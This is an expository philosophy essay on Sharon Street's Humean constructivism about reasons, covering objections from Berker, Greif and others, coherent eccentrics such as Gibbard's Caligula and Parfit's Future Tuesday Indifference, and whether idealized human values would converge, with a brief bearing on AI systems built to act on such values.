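# Sharon Street's Humean Constructivism, Ideally Coherent Eccentrics and Whether Idealized Values Agree

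## Idealized values and the question of whether they agree

An ideally coherent Caligula is an imagined version of the Roman emperor who values torturing others for fun above everything else. He gets no facts wrong, and his values don't contradict one another. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics*, Sharon Street accepts that such a man might have no reason to stop torturing people. Some philosophers consider this a serious drawback of her theory.

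The case is part of a larger question about whether people would value the same things if they corrected their own errors. Most people want some things only because they have a fact wrong, and most hold some values that conflict with each other. Philosophers ask this question because many of them think a person's corrected values determine what that person has reason to do. It also matters in practice to anyone who proposes to build an AI system that acts on improved human values, since the builder needs to know whether there is one set of such values or many.

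### Reasons and standpoints

In everyday speech a reason is often just an explanation, as when a driver's reason for speeding was that he was late. A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of doing, wanting or believing something, whether or not anyone acts on it. Ice on the road is a normative reason for the driver to slow down even if he has not noticed it. Much recent work on the foundations of ethics treats this as the basic notion. Greif (2025) explains in *A Critique of Metaethical Constructivism* that this work assumes claims about what is good, just or virtuous can be translated into claims about what reasons people have, so that the facts about reasons settle every normative fact. This is why the debate gives so much weight to what reasons one imaginary emperor has.

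Street's theory covers moral reasons along with all others. Sobel (2017), in *How to be a Subjectivist*, also ties reasons to attitudes but defends a more limited view, on which a person's own attitudes settle what is good for her and what she has reason to do, but not what is morally right. A subjectivist like Sobel can say that Caligula acts wrongly but has no reason to stop. Sobel admits that this is counterintuitive and that the subjectivist needs to explain it.

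An evaluative standpoint is the whole set of a person's values and judgments about reasons. In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, Street (2006) includes desires, approval and disapproval, unreflective tendencies to feel that one thing calls for another, and judgments about what is worthwhile or right, even those a person holds without being aware of them. In her work on constructivism, she does not distinguish valuing from judging. A Harvard seminar handout, *Applications in Metaethics* (2013), glosses her assumption as the view that to value something is to judge oneself to have reason to promote it. Sobel would rather start from liking and wanting. He thinks chocolate ice cream is better for him than vanilla because he likes it better, not because he believes it is better.

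Street also uses the phrase "practical point of view", which leaves open whose point of view it is. Schwartz and Velasco (2019) consider the claim that Ann has reason to buy a calculator. On one natural reading, the claim would have to follow from Ann's own outlook, and on another, from the outlook of an agent in general. They argue that it follows from neither. The difference between these outlooks is large in Caligula's case, because his own contains nothing against torture, while Kantians hope to find something against it in the outlook that every agent has just by being an agent.

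### Where Street draws the line between realism and antirealism

Street uses "realism about value" to mean the view that at least some evaluative truths hold independently of all our evaluative attitudes. Antirealists deny that any do. Some antirealists are nihilists, who think there are no normative truths. Street is an antirealist but not a nihilist, and she thinks that people have plenty of reasons.

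Street's 2006 paper clarifies that an antirealist can agree that a person has reasons she does not believe she has, but denies that any truth about her reasons holds independently of the entire body of attitudes she has or would have on reflection. Suppose a woman's reasons depend on what she would judge in reflective equilibrium, the state she would reach by adjusting her judgments until they supported one another. She may be far from that state today, and so wrong about her reasons.

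The other clarification concerns judgments about people's characters. If Hitler had valued peace and universal human rights, he would not have been morally depraved, so in one sense the truth that he was depraved depends on his attitudes. Realists accept this. They hold that, given what Hitler did value, he was depraved whatever anyone thinks, including what Hitler himself would think on his best reflection. A realist can therefore say that a perfectly coherent Caligula is wrong about what matters.

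Berker (2014), in *Does Evolutionary Psychology Show That Normativity Is Mind-Dependent?*, explains the kind of dependence at issue by updating a question from Plato's *Euthyphro*: do I have reason to do something because my attitudes favour it, or do they favour it because I have reason to do it? He still finds the line between realism and antirealism odd. Preference utilitarians say that the right act is the one that best serves everyone's preferences. Since preferences are attitudes, these utilitarians seem to be antirealists, although most people would expect the theory to be open to realists too. This problem is resolved if the principle that everyone's preferences count is true regardless of what anyone thinks, because the utilitarian is then a realist about the principle itself.

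Berker believes that Street in effect takes this option, and he objects that David Lewis and Bernard Williams, whom she names as fellow antirealists, then no longer qualify. He also doubts that anyone besides Street has defended so thorough an antirealism without being a nihilist. His objection is partly about labels, but the extra step is useful to anyone thinking about AI, because "give everyone's idealized values equal weight" is also a normative principle, and we can ask whether it too holds independently of what people value.

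Antirealists can disagree about Caligula. Christine Korsgaard, the leading contemporary Kantian in this debate, also derives reasons from the agent's standpoint, and Street counts her as an antirealist. But Korsgaard thinks that Caligula necessarily violates standards he cannot disown.

### Why theories of this kind idealize

People's actual attitudes make a poor foundation for reasons, as Sobel shows with an example. Someone wants to drink from a glass that he reasonably believes holds gin and tonic, but it holds petrol and tonic. If his desire were enough to give him a reason, he would have a reason to drink petrol. But the desire rests on a false belief. Once he learns what is in the glass, he no longer wants to drink it, though he still wants a gin and tonic. His original desire was therefore mistaken by the standard of what he already wanted, and we can recognize this without criticizing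 his tastes.

Idealization replaces a person's actual values with those she would have under improved conditions. In the petrol case, the improvement needed is full information. Many theorists require the person not only to have true beliefs but also to appreciate what each option would be like for her.

Coherence has a different role from information. The Harvard handout describes Beth, who judges that she has conclusive reason to eat the bowl of chili in front of her and also conclusive reason to live a long, healthy life. She doesn't know that the chili contains peanuts, to which she has a fatal allergy. If Beth learned this, she would know that she cannot have both things, but not which to give up. Almost anybody would find the choice obvious because they care more about staying alive than about eating the chili, and the facts about peanuts don't give them that preference. If Beth cared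 more about the chili, she could resolve the conflict in favor of eating it.

A person can therefore be well informed and still have conflicting values, or have perfectly coherent values and still be wrong about what is in her glass. The ideally coherent Caligula is also well informed, so whatever is wrong with him is not the kind of factual mistake made by the man who reached for the petrol.

Defining the improved condition as one in which people want what is worth wanting would quickly rule out Caligula. Sobel calls this kind of idealization substantive, and a subjectivist cannot use it, because it presupposes a standard of worth prior to anyone's attitudes. Sobel allows only procedural idealization, such as removing false beliefs or inconsistencies, which does not directly exclude any particular object of desire. He adds that being procedural is not enough. A rule that privileged whatever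 people want on Tuesdays, or while wearing a hat, or on heroin would also exclude nothing directly, but nobody would think that it revealed what they care about. The restriction to procedural improvements matters a good deal for the question of agreement, because under a substantive idealization everyone agrees by definition and we learn nothing about people from their agreement.

Some critics, including David Enoch, doubt that theorists of this kind are entitled to idealize. If attitudes make things valuable, it is not obvious why improved attitudes should have more authority than actual ones. Sobel answers that a good procedure brings out the agent's genuine concerns. This is convincing in the petrol case, but less so for long reflection, which can change a person as well as inform her. Joe Carlsmith worries about antirealists who define normative truth as whatever their inquiry finally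 concludes. Such an inquiry seems unconstrained to him, because it could drift towards maximizing bricks, and if it ended there, maximizing bricks would be right by definition.

His worry also bears on agreement. A realist can readily explain why careful people might come to agree by saying that they are all studying the same truths. An antirealist can't appeal to such truths, so if reflection brings people together, the cause must be the demands of coherence or what they already had in common when they began.

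### Three claims that are easy to run together

Convergence is the claim that different people's values would come to agree once idealized. Kantians make this claim about the moral values of every possible agent. A more modest version covers only human beings. Neither version requires everyone to have the same tastes. If one person prefers flannel pyjamas and another cotton, each has reason to buy a different pair, and their preferences don't conflict. Conflict arises when people's values favor incompatible treatment of the same thing, as Caligula's values and his victims' do over how the victims are treated.

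An argument that starts from Caligula and ends with artificial intelligence passes through three claims:

1. The possibility claim: some possible coherent agents have radically different values.
2. The human divergence claim: the values of actual people would still differ after idealization.
3. The favouring claim: an AI system with a single value target, meaning one set of values or one procedure that it is built to act on, would then have to favour some idealized standpoints over others.

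Each claim needs its own argument. The possibility claim is about what coherence permits, so philosophers can test it without empirical research, by describing an agent and looking for a contradiction. Sobel expects them to find none. He says it would be surprising if everyone who made something ugly had to be incoherent, and immorality likewise seems to him mean and selfish rather than self-contradictory.

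The possibility claim does not imply the human divergence claim. The divergence claim is about living people, who share an ancestry and much of their experience, and an imaginary emperor is not evidence about them. Street's own theory does not settle whether their idealized values would agree. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, in the same passage that introduces Caligula, that procedural improvement of most people's attitudes might well support ordinary morality, and Street argued in 2006 that natural selection has left deep common patterns in what humans value. The reverse inference is somewhat better. If fully informed and coherent people remained divided, then coherence would permit more than one set of values, although perhaps none as remote as Caligula's.

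The favouring claim does not follow from human divergence either. People who differ may accept a compromise, or their values may overlap enough for an AI system to act on the overlap alone. The second possibility is roughly the hope behind coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that an AI act on what humanity would want if it knew more and had reflected further, so far as those wishes agree. But agreement in values does not always prevent favouring. One judgment that Street finds widespread is that we owe more to our own children than to strangers. Two parents can fully share that judgment and still each want the last place in a lifeboat to go to their own child.

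Normative realists hold that there are truths about reasons that don't depend on anyone's attitudes, so a person can be fully coherent and still mistaken. Kantian constructivists deny that a coherent Caligula is possible because, as Korsgaard argues, anyone who values anything must value humanity in herself and in others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011) sets out her argument. Those who appeal to a shared human nature can grant that a coherent Caligula is possible and reply that real people are enough alike for their idealized values to agree. Humean constructivists, most prominently Street, hold that a person's reasons are whatever follows from that person's own standpoint, so whether two people's reasons agree depends a great deal on the values each started with. Guardo, in *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality*, classes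 this view as subjectivist.

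## Street's view that reasons follow from each agent's own standpoint

Street has stated her view in two ways. In "Constructivism about Reasons" (2008), a consideration is a reason for a person, A, to act because the judgment that it is one "withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of A's other judgments about reasons" (p. 223, quoted in Guardo). In *What is Constructivism in Ethics and Metaethics?* (2010), Street rejected the usual description of constructivism as a view about procedures and offered what she calls the practical standpoint characterization, on which a normative claim is true when it is "entailed from within the practical point of view" (p. 367, quoted in Schwartz and Velasco, *Towards a semantics for metanormative constructivism*, 2018).

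The change matters because a procedure suggests somebody who carries it out, and we would then have to ask what that person would decide. Street draws a comparison with baseball, where Derek Jeter slides into second base before the fielder catches the ball. Street thinks he is safe because that follows from the rules and what happened on the field, not because an ideal umpire would call him safe. A person's reasons likewise follow from her values and the facts, and Greif stresses that they do so even if she never works them out. On this reading, saying what she would want after perfect reflection describes what already follows from what she values now.

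Whether a person has a reason to do something depends on that person's own standpoint, not the speaker's. If one of Caligula's victims says that Caligula has reason to stop and Caligula denies it, they really disagree, and Caligula's values determine which of them is right.

Street's main argument for putting attitudes first starts from the claim that natural selection has had an enormous influence on what people value. Creatures who saw danger as a reason to approach, or kinship as a reason to attack, left few descendants. Realists have to explain how this history relates to the truths about reasons that they believe hold whatever anyone values. If there is no relation, it would be an astonishing coincidence if many of our values matched those truths. Reflection could not correct our values, because people can only assess some of them using others with the same history. Realists could instead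 say that selection favoured ancestors who could grasp the truths about reasons. That is a scientific hypothesis, and Street thinks a simpler one is better, namely that caring for children and returning favours helped our ancestors reproduce, whether or not they had reason to do these things. Realists contest both parts of the argument. Street thinks antirealists avoid the problem, because on their view evolution and other causes gave people their first values, and truths about reasons depend on those values.

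### Constructing all reasons or only some

Other constructivists have been less ambitious. John Rawls constructs principles of political justice from claims about fair bargaining and about the freedom and equality of persons. T. M. Scanlon constructs right and wrong from the claim that we have reason to live with others on terms that nobody could reasonably reject. Street calls such views restricted, because they take some normative claims for granted and construct others from them. A realist can accept a restricted view, and Scanlon is a realist about the reasons he starts from. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rawls later presented his theory as a practical doctrine, neutral on what makes a normative claim true.

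Street wants a thoroughgoing constructivism, in which every reason is constructed. She therefore has to describe the practical point of view without assuming that anything in particular is worth valuing. She calls this a formal characterization, meaning an account of what it is to value anything at all.

Street presents the thoroughgoing view as a restricted view with its limits removed. In his seminar handout *Applications in Metaethics*, Selim Berker says he thinks the two are much further apart. On a restricted view, the judgments used to construct principles must themselves be correct, since unfair bargaining conditions would produce unfair principles. On the thoroughgoing view, a person's starting judgments don't have to meet this requirement. Street illustrates this with two simple organisms, one that values only its own survival and one that values only its own death. Neither is making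 a mistake, because neither has another value that could count against the one it has. When they come across a poisonous plant, the first has reason to leave it alone and the second has reason to eat it.

### How a judgment withstands scrutiny

Most people have thousands of values, so they can test most of their judgments against others they hold. Street's main example is a woman who judges that she must get to Rome immediately and knows that she can only get there by plane. According to Street, she cannot in full awareness also judge that she has no reason at all to board a plane. If she sincerely sees no reason to board, then whatever she means by "I must get to Rome", she isn't judging that she must, even irrationally. Street compares her to a "parent" without children, who isn't a parent at all, rather than a bad one.

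The next part of the argument covers people who don't know the relevant facts. Berker sets it out in steps, which in the Rome case are roughly these:

1. Anyone who judges that she must get to Rome, and who knows that flying is the only way, will judge that she has a reason to fly if she gives the matter her full attention.
2. If flying really is the only way, she has a reason to fly by her own lights, even if she believes that a fast train would do.
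3. The judgment that she has a reason to fly therefore withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of her other judgments.
4. She therefore has a reason to fly.

Street needs an account of what "follows" means here, and Schwartz and Velasco try to supply one. Ann, who values counting blades of grass above all else, has reason to buy a calculator. Her deliberation ends in a plan to buy one rather than a claim about her own reasons. So Schwartz and Velasco treat "Ann ought to buy a calculator" as a comment on her deliberation. The comment is true if the plan to buy one follows from her plans and beliefs taken together. A plan follows if Ann carries it out in every possible situation in which her beliefs are true and her other plans succeed.

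Often no single plan follows in this strict sense. Someone who wants to get to Amarillo could walk, take the bus or drive. For such cases they also rank the options by how well each satisfies the agent's values, and say that the agent ought to do whatever is part of every top-ranked option. Having *a* reason requires less. Walking north slightly raises the traveller's chance of reaching Amarillo, so he has some reason to walk, though much more reason to drive.

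This account is clearer than Street's own wording, but it needs a correction before she can use it. It works from the agent's beliefs, which can be false, so it implies that the man who mistook petrol for gin has a reason to drink it. To get the result Street wants, we have to replace his beliefs with the facts.

### Conflicts and mistakes

The Rome case involves only one goal. When a person has several, having conclusive reason, by her own lights, to do something doesn't always give her conclusive reason to take the necessary means. Berker shows this with Beth, who wants both the chili and a long life and doesn't know about the peanuts. A rule without exceptions would give her conclusive reason both to eat the chili and not to eat it. Street therefore adds that the action must not conflict with anything the person "more deeply" judges that she has reason to do.

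The depth of a judgment depends on how strongly the person holds it and on "how close to the center of her total web of normative judgments" it lies. Beth's wish to live is strong, and it is central because almost everything else she values depends on it. She therefore has conclusive reason not to eat the chili.

Further judgments can also settle a conflict. Alex wants to keep smoking and also wants to stay healthy, and he has some view of how much future health he would give up for present pleasure. That view is open to scrutiny too. If he needs good health to finish projects he has planned for his seventies, he may be underestimating how much his health matters to him. Some conflicts may have no resolution, and Street accepts that there would then be no fact about what the person has reason to do.

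So a person can be wrong about her own reasons either by getting a fact wrong, like the traveller who believes in the fast train, or by holding a judgment that her other judgments count against. Street's 2006 paper gives the example of a man who thinks that someone's membership in an "out-group" is a reason to treat them worse. He is mistaken if this judgment would not survive in reflective equilibrium. Other people may notice this before he does, and if they understand his values and the facts better than he does, they also know his reasons better.

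This allows for a lot of moral criticism, but it doesn't tell us whether corrected people would agree. Suppose that Nora, Felix and Ruth each make the same three judgments:

- (H) Nobody may cause human suffering for minor enjoyment.
- (S) Species makes no difference to whether suffering counts.
- (M) I have no reason to give up meat.

All three also accept that meat production causes serious suffering for minor enjoyment. Given that fact, any two of the judgments are consistent, but the three together are not. H and S together imply that they should give up meat. Someone who keeps H and M has to say that animal suffering counts for less, and someone who keeps S and M has to allow suffering for minor enjoyment even when the victims are human.

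In a simplified model that is not Street's, each judgment gets a number for how deep it lies, and each person keeps the consistent set of judgments with the highest total.

| Person | Depth of H, S, M | Keep H and S | Keep H and M | Keep S and M | Gives up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nora | 6, 4, 2 | 10 | 8 | 6 | M |
| Felix | 6, 2, 4 | 8 | 10 | 6 | S |
| Ruth | 2, 4, 6 | 6 | 8 | 10 | H |
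| Felix with one more judgment | 6, 2, 4, and 3 tied to S | 11 | 10 | 9 | M |

Nora gives up meat, Felix decides that species matters after all, and Ruth drops the ban on making humans suffer for minor enjoyment. They started with the same opinions and the same facts, and none of them made a mistake. In the last row, Felix has one more judgment, with a depth of 3, that depends on S. Perhaps he thinks that tormenting a dog is as bad as tormenting a child who would suffer just as much. Dropping M now wins by 11 to 10, so he agrees with Nora.

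Few people hold H as lightly as Ruth does, and most have other convictions that depend on it, so her result is less alarming than it looks. If Ruth had one such conviction, of depth 3, keeping H and M would win by 11 to 10, and she would give up S, as Felix did at first. Coherence alone therefore doesn't determine whether people agree or diverge, which also depends on how deeply they hold the judgments they share and on what else they believe.

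### Whether the view is free of normative assumptions

Street says she is only analysing what valuing is and relies on no view about what is worth valuing. Berker thinks she relies on one at the last step of the Rome argument, where she moves from "by her own lights she has a reason to fly" to "she has a reason to fly". To show this, he runs the same argument with a judgment about someone else. Suppose Anna judges that Bill must get to Rome immediately, and flying is the only way. By Anna's lights, Bill has a reason to fly, but it doesn't follow that he has one, since he may have no wish to go to Rome. The concept of judging is the same in both arguments, so it can't explain why one works and the other fails.

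Berker finds a similar assumption in the appeal to depth. Street anticipated this objection in a footnote, where she says that we are asking about this agent's reasons, not someone else's, and that in an important sense the agent is to be identified with her strongest and most central values. Berker replies that the claim that a person's identity determines her reasons is itself normative.

Schwartz and Velasco offer Street a better defence. R. Jay Wallace asks what gives the rules of practical reasoning their authority if those rules are not themselves normative truths. Schwartz and Velasco reply that the rules need no authority. If "Bill ought to fly" just means that flying follows from Bill's attitudes, then Anna's attitudes are irrelevant, and no extra principle is needed to explain why. They cite Lewis Carroll's tortoise, who accepts the premises of an argument but insists on another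 premise saying that the conclusion follows, and then another, so that he never reaches the conclusion. A reasoner who demands a further norm before taking the means to her ends makes the same mistake.

I think this deals with Bill, but it doesn't remove Berker's underlying doubt. Someone can agree that torturing people follows from Caligula's attitudes and still ask whether he ought to do it. Berker uses G. E. Moore's open-question argument to conclude that no claim about which non-normative facts make normative claims true is true by definition. If competent speakers can deny that "ought" means what Schwartz and Velasco propose, the proposal is one more theory of what people ought to do. Street can still hold her view, but she can't claim that it is neutral.

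Street also defends her view by claiming that constructivism itself follows from every possible standpoint. Even an alien investigator with entirely different values could work through the evolutionary argument and come to accept it. In *Applications in Metaethics*, Berker responds by imagining an alien whose deepest belief about reasons is that a coherent Caligula has no conclusive reason to torture. The alien could reject some premise of Street's argument rather than give up that belief.

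Guardo reaches a similar conclusion from Street's own commitments. Street extends constructivism to reasons for belief, so what counts as good evidence for someone also depends on that person's standpoint. Guardo imagines Shannon, who usually accepts what her evidence makes likely but thinks she shouldn't accept a conclusion that would make her severely depressed. Concluding that most of her values are wrong would do that, so Street's argument doesn't work against her. Guardo doesn't consider this a serious problem, since actual realists share the standards of evidence that the argument relies on. This seems right, but it means the case for Street's view depends on its audience happening to share those standards.

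Berker also points out that Street's answer to the evolutionary problem covers only some of our judgments. On her view, my values make most of my judgments about my own reasons true, however I came by those values. But I also judge what other people have reason to do, and the truth of those judgments depends on their values. Street could reply that evolution gave us all similar values. Berker thinks this assumes more agreement than we find, and it wouldn't help with creatures with a different evolutionary history. He prefers the reply that I can find out what other people value and work out their reasons from that, although I would then need to know that constructivism is true.

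### Which attitudes make up the standpoint

The philosopher of action Michael Bratman asks whether judgments about value are the right starting point. Mitchell-Yellin (2015) sets out this challenge in *Aligning with the Good* and answers it on Street's behalf. Bratman's example is Jean-Paul Sartre's young man, who has to choose between looking after his sick mother and joining the Free French. He chooses to join. Judging that this was the better choice would seem to imply that someone else in his position would be wrong to stay at home, but he needn't think so. Bratman concludes that the young man is guided partly by a commitment of his will, which doesn't bind anyone else. Similarly, parents' love for their children shapes most of what they take themselves to have reason to do, yet they don't think strangers are mistaken for not sharing it.

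Mitchell-Yellin begins his reply by noting that people judge many things valuable without valuing those things themselves. He judges a life of meditation on a mountaintop to be worthwhile, but it isn't for him. Following Samuel Scheffler, he says valuing something involves judging it valuable, having emotions that respond to it, thinking one has reason to have those emotions, and being motivated in certain ways. He then takes the agent's standpoint to consist of the value judgments that are part of valuing in this fuller sense. The judgment that meditation is worthwhile requires others only to respect people who choose that life, and he thinks the young man's choice deserves the same respect.

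It is less clear that the young man has to expect anyone's respect, since he could join the resistance and accept that his mother's friends will despise him for it. But even if this part of the reply fails, the distinction between valuing something and judging it valuable is useful, because it lets an agent's standpoint include love and personal choice without making them claims about what everyone should do. To accept the distinction, Street has to give up her assumption that valuing and judging valuable are the same thing. This changes the question of agreement, because two people can agree about everything they judge to be worthwhile and still value very different things.

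### Greif's objections

Greif raises five objections, and the first continues Berker's complaint about depth. Street's rules are supposed to be conditions that anyone must meet to count as valuing at all. Greif imagines Joe, who cares more about his long-term health than about smoking, but who reasons from his wish to smoke and concludes that he needn't live so long. Joe may be irrational, but he is still valuing something. So the rule that stronger values come first is not part of what valuing is, and without some such rule the theory gives no answer when values conflict. Greif also asks how several weaker values compare with one strong one. In the example of Felix, if we add up the numbers, his extra judgment leads him to give up M. If he instead starts from his deepest judgment and works downwards, he keeps H and then M, and rejects S no matter what depends on it.

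Street's best reply is that a person's standpoint already contains much of the ordering. Greif doubts that anyone has views about the order in which to consider her values, but people do have views about particular trade-offs, such as how much risk a cigarette is worth. Those views are part of the standpoint too. They will settle many conflicts, though not all, and they can conflict with one another.

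Greif's next objection concerns Alex the smoker. Suppose Alex knows that his other values count decisively against smoking, but says "To hell with it!" and lights another cigarette. He may be acting against his values, or he may have just changed them. Greif sees no way for Street to tell which, and so no way for her to say that Alex has made a mistake. But there may still be a fact about which he did, even if one outburst doesn't reveal it. On Scheffler's account of valuing, Alex wouldn't stop valuing his health until he stopped worrying about his lungs and stopped thinking he had reason to worry, and few people change that quickly.

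Greif also argues that the theory is nothing new, because it makes moral truth relative to individuals. Street can accept most of this, because she holds that nobody can ask whether a judgment is correct without at least implicitly referring to some standpoint. Her view still differs from the familiar kind of relativism, on which the speaker's values determine whether a judgment is correct, and calling it relativism doesn't show that it is false.

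The objection about regret is harder to answer. Suppose a former member of the Ku Klux Klan now deeply regrets having joined, though at the time he had no relevant facts wrong and valued nothing that counted decisively against joining. On Street's view he had no conclusive reason to stay out, and Greif infers that he can't be right to regret it. Street could reply that the man regrets the harm he did to people. He cares about those people now, so he has good reason to wish that nobody had hurt them. His regret is then about the past, as Greif thinks it should be. But he still can't truthfully say that he had conclusive reason to act differently, which many people who regret their actions want to say.

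The last objection is that mistakes can change what is right. Suppose I wrongly conclude that one of my values conflicts with the rest, and I abandon it. My reasons now follow from the values I have left, and after a few more such mistakes they may be quite different from the reasons I would have had if I had thought clearly. Greif finds it hard to take reasons seriously if they can depend on errors. Street can reply that each mistake was a mistake by the standards I had when I made it, and that everyone's values have some accidental causes anyway. That is a fair defence of the theory, but agreement still faces another obstacle, because two people could start with identical values and end up with different reasons if one of them once reasoned badly.

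## Caligula and other coherent agents with repugnant or strange values

Philosophers have imagined several people, including a version of Caligula, who make no mistakes of fact or logic and still want terrible or pointless things. Street calls these people ideally coherent eccentrics.

### Where the cases come from

The most famous early example comes from David Hume's *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), where he says it would not be contrary to reason for him to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on his finger. He was illustrating his own view rather than raising a problem for it. He thought people use reason to find out the facts and the means to their ends, and that no preference is in itself contrary to reason.

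John Rawls was almost as untroubled by an example of his own in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). An intelligent man supports himself by solving difficult mathematical problems for a fee, but his only pleasure is counting blades of grass in parks and on lawns. Rawls says we would first look for some other explanation, perhaps that the man dislikes company and counts grass to avoid it. If there is none, and he really enjoys this and nothing else, Rawls concludes that counting grass is good for him.

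Later writers used such people to object to theories that require only information and consistency. Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) describes a man who doesn't care about pain he will suffer on any future Tuesday. Allan Gibbard's *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990) describes a coherent anorexic who would rather starve to death than have a body plump enough to keep her alive.

The Caligula example is also Gibbard's, but scholars disagree about where it first appears. *Constructing Ourselves as Moral Agents* (Barros 2019), which defends Street's kind of constructivism, cites page 145 of Gibbard's 1999 article on Korsgaard. The Kantian philosopher Carla Bagnoli credits what seems to be the same example to Gibbard's 1990 book, without giving a page. The 1999 article is the safer attribution. The anorexic example comes from the 1990 book, so the sources of the two examples would be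 easy to mix up.

Gibbard's Caligula also differs a little from the one in most retellings, because his only policy in life is to maximize the suffering of others. A man who tortures for fun might get bored or be content with a convincing simulation. A man who merely values torture above everything else can have weaker values that give him some reason to stop, though never enough. Gibbard's Caligula has no values that could count even slightly against torture.

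### Street's reply to the objection

Opponents use these characters to argue against Street's view. If reasons follow from the agent's own values, then a coherent Claudius who loves gardening has reason to garden, and a coherent Caligula has conclusive reason to torture. But Caligula obviously has no such reason, they say, so reasons don't follow from the agent's own values. Street accepts that her view implies Caligula has conclusive reason to torture, so she has to question whether he is obviously making a mistake.

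Street discusses such eccentrics in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). To test her view, we have to imagine someone who lacks the other values of an ordinary human being. Writers usually introduce an eccentric in a sentence or two, so readers naturally imagine an ordinary person with one appalling preference. That person would be making a mistake even on Street's view, because nearly everything else he cared about would count against the preference.

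To be fully coherent, Gibbard's Caligula must lack nearly everything we recognize in a person. He eats and sleeps only to keep up his strength for hurting people. He has no friends, since he would mind if a friend suffered. He doesn't want praise or revenge. If he meets a more efficient torturer, he lets him take over without jealousy, and if his own death would cause enough grief, he dies willingly. By contrast, ancient writers describe the historical emperor as vain and terrified of thunder, and when his sister Drusilla died, he had the Senate make her a goddess. A critic reasoning with him could, at least in principle, have appealed to any of these attachments and fears.

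Street thinks that once we describe the agent properly, it resembles a different form of life more than a confused human. Suppose intelligent aliens arrive who hunt people for sport and have never valued anything that counts against it. We would certainly defend ourselves, but it is much less clear that the aliens have overlooked something. The same reasoning applies to the anorexic. A real woman who starves herself usually wants other things she can have only if she lives, so Street can say she has reason to eat. The coherent version wants none of those things, and few of us have met anyone like her.

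Barros adds that when people disagree about values, one of the main things they do is look for inconsistencies in what the other person says. We are used to finding them, so we probably expect to find them in Caligula too. Barros predicts that some of our dissatisfaction would fade if we really believed there were none, but he thinks some would remain and admits that somebody would have to run an experiment to test this.

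This weakens the objection more than it supports Street. We may become less confident that an agent is mistaken as he becomes stranger, but that may only be because we are less able to judge him. Realists can still say that he is coherent but mistaken, however alien he seems, and Kantians can say that nobody with such values could be coherent.

### The man who does not care about Tuesdays

Parfit imagines a man who cares about his pleasures and pains as other people do, except for those that will fall on a future Tuesday. He would choose great suffering on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. He doesn't believe that pain hurts less on Tuesdays or that he will be a different person by then. Parfit calls this indifference "a bare fact". Because the man harms nobody else, he is a cleaner test than Caligula of whether someone can be coherent and still have the wrong preferences.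 It is hard to think about Caligula's reasons without also thinking about his victims.

Suppose that on Sunday an agent with Future Tuesday Indifference has to schedule an operation. He can have it on Tuesday without an anaesthetic, or on Wednesday with one and wake up with a sore throat. He picks Tuesday. Street asks us to imagine what happens to him when Tuesday comes, and Richard Chappell's *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) sets out the two possibilities she considers.

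In one version of Parfit's case, the man's preferences switch at midnight. He wakes up on Tuesday horrified by what he has arranged and tries to get out of it. If he is clever, he will have foreseen this on Sunday and paid the hospital to ignore anything he says. His earlier stages and his Tuesday stage therefore work against each other. Parfit's wording fits this version, because he says that throughout every Tuesday the man cares in the normal way about what is happening to him.

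Chappell agrees that this complicates the example. It is almost as if a new agent took over the body every Tuesday, and we begin to wonder whether the man is wronging someone on Sunday, which is a different question from whether he is irrational. *The Politics of the Self* takes the idea further, describing creatures whose lives consist of very brief units, each as indifferent to all the others as hermits might be to one another. Hermits who never interact don't need shared standards, but the man's stages share a body and can ruin each other's plans.

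On Street's view, the man has no reason on Sunday to spare himself agony on Tuesday unless something he cares about on Sunday gives him one. Shemmer (2019), in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, cites Street's 2009 paper for the view that only a person's current attitudes determine that person's reasons. Other subjectivists disagree. Sobel thinks that if a person will later have a reason to get something, that person has a reason now to help bring it about. On Sobel's view, the man has a reason on Sunday to prevent the pain because he will have a reason on Tuesday to stop it. He is therefore making a mistake, even though all truths about his reasons depend on his attitudes.

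Sobel defends his principle by saying that people persist through time, so the concerns of a person's later self are her own. Shemmer thinks this assumes what it is supposed to prove. He points out that his birthday in ten years will be his own, but that gives him no reason to celebrate it today. He also imagines knowing that he will one day lose all his intellectual interests and live for money. He doesn't think he must start working now for the success of a life that doesn't attract him.

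The money example is convincing, but most of us find future agony harder to dismiss than a future self's taste for wealth. Shemmer replies that agony is special only in being extreme. He thinks future reasons sometimes give us present ones, depending on how far a person is justified in keeping her attitudes to the future stable, and that people often misjudge what they really care about now. This view helps with reckless mountaineers who think they don't care about ending up in a wheelchair, but it doesn't obviously help with Parfit's man, who by stipulation knows exactly what he cares about.

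Street's other possibility is that the man's preferences never change, so he doesn't mind the pain even while he has it. She calls this man Indy. Perhaps because of some bizarre evolutionary history, he feels detached from pain every Tuesday, a little like a Buddhist monk walking on hot coals. He feels the pain but stays emotionally calm, and he is just as calm when he anticipates or remembers it. When we imagine him in this much detail, he doesn't seem irrational, because he is planning around his unusual constitution, as someone who can't feel the cold might do when planning a winter holiday.

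Chappell objects that Indy isn't really indifferent to Tuesdays. If we locked him in a dungeon without a clock, he might notice one day that he no longer minded pain and conclude that it must be Tuesday. His detachment comes before any belief about the date. So he experiences pain differently on Tuesdays, and his preferences may be responding to that difference. Many people would rather have pain at a time when it won't make them suffer.

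Chappell therefore describes a third man, whose psychology is the same every day and whose indifference depends on the idea of Tuesday, so that his beliefs about the date affect how he feels. If he wrongly thinks it is Wednesday, pain on a Tuesday is as agonizing for him as pain on any other day, and telling him it is Tuesday might work as an anaesthetic.

To separate this man from Indy, Chappell offers a choice:

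1. We wait until Tuesday and use a machine to give him the complete experience of intense suffering, after making him believe that it is Wednesday so that he can't detach himself from it.
2. We wait until Wednesday and use the machine to make him suffer moderately.

Anyone who is truly indifferent to future Tuesdays will choose the intense suffering. If Indy chooses the moderate suffering, he is sane, but he cared about suffering on Tuesdays all along and had never had to face any. If he chooses the intense suffering, he no longer seems reasonable. Either way, Chappell says, Street hasn't made genuine indifference to Tuesdays look any less irrational.

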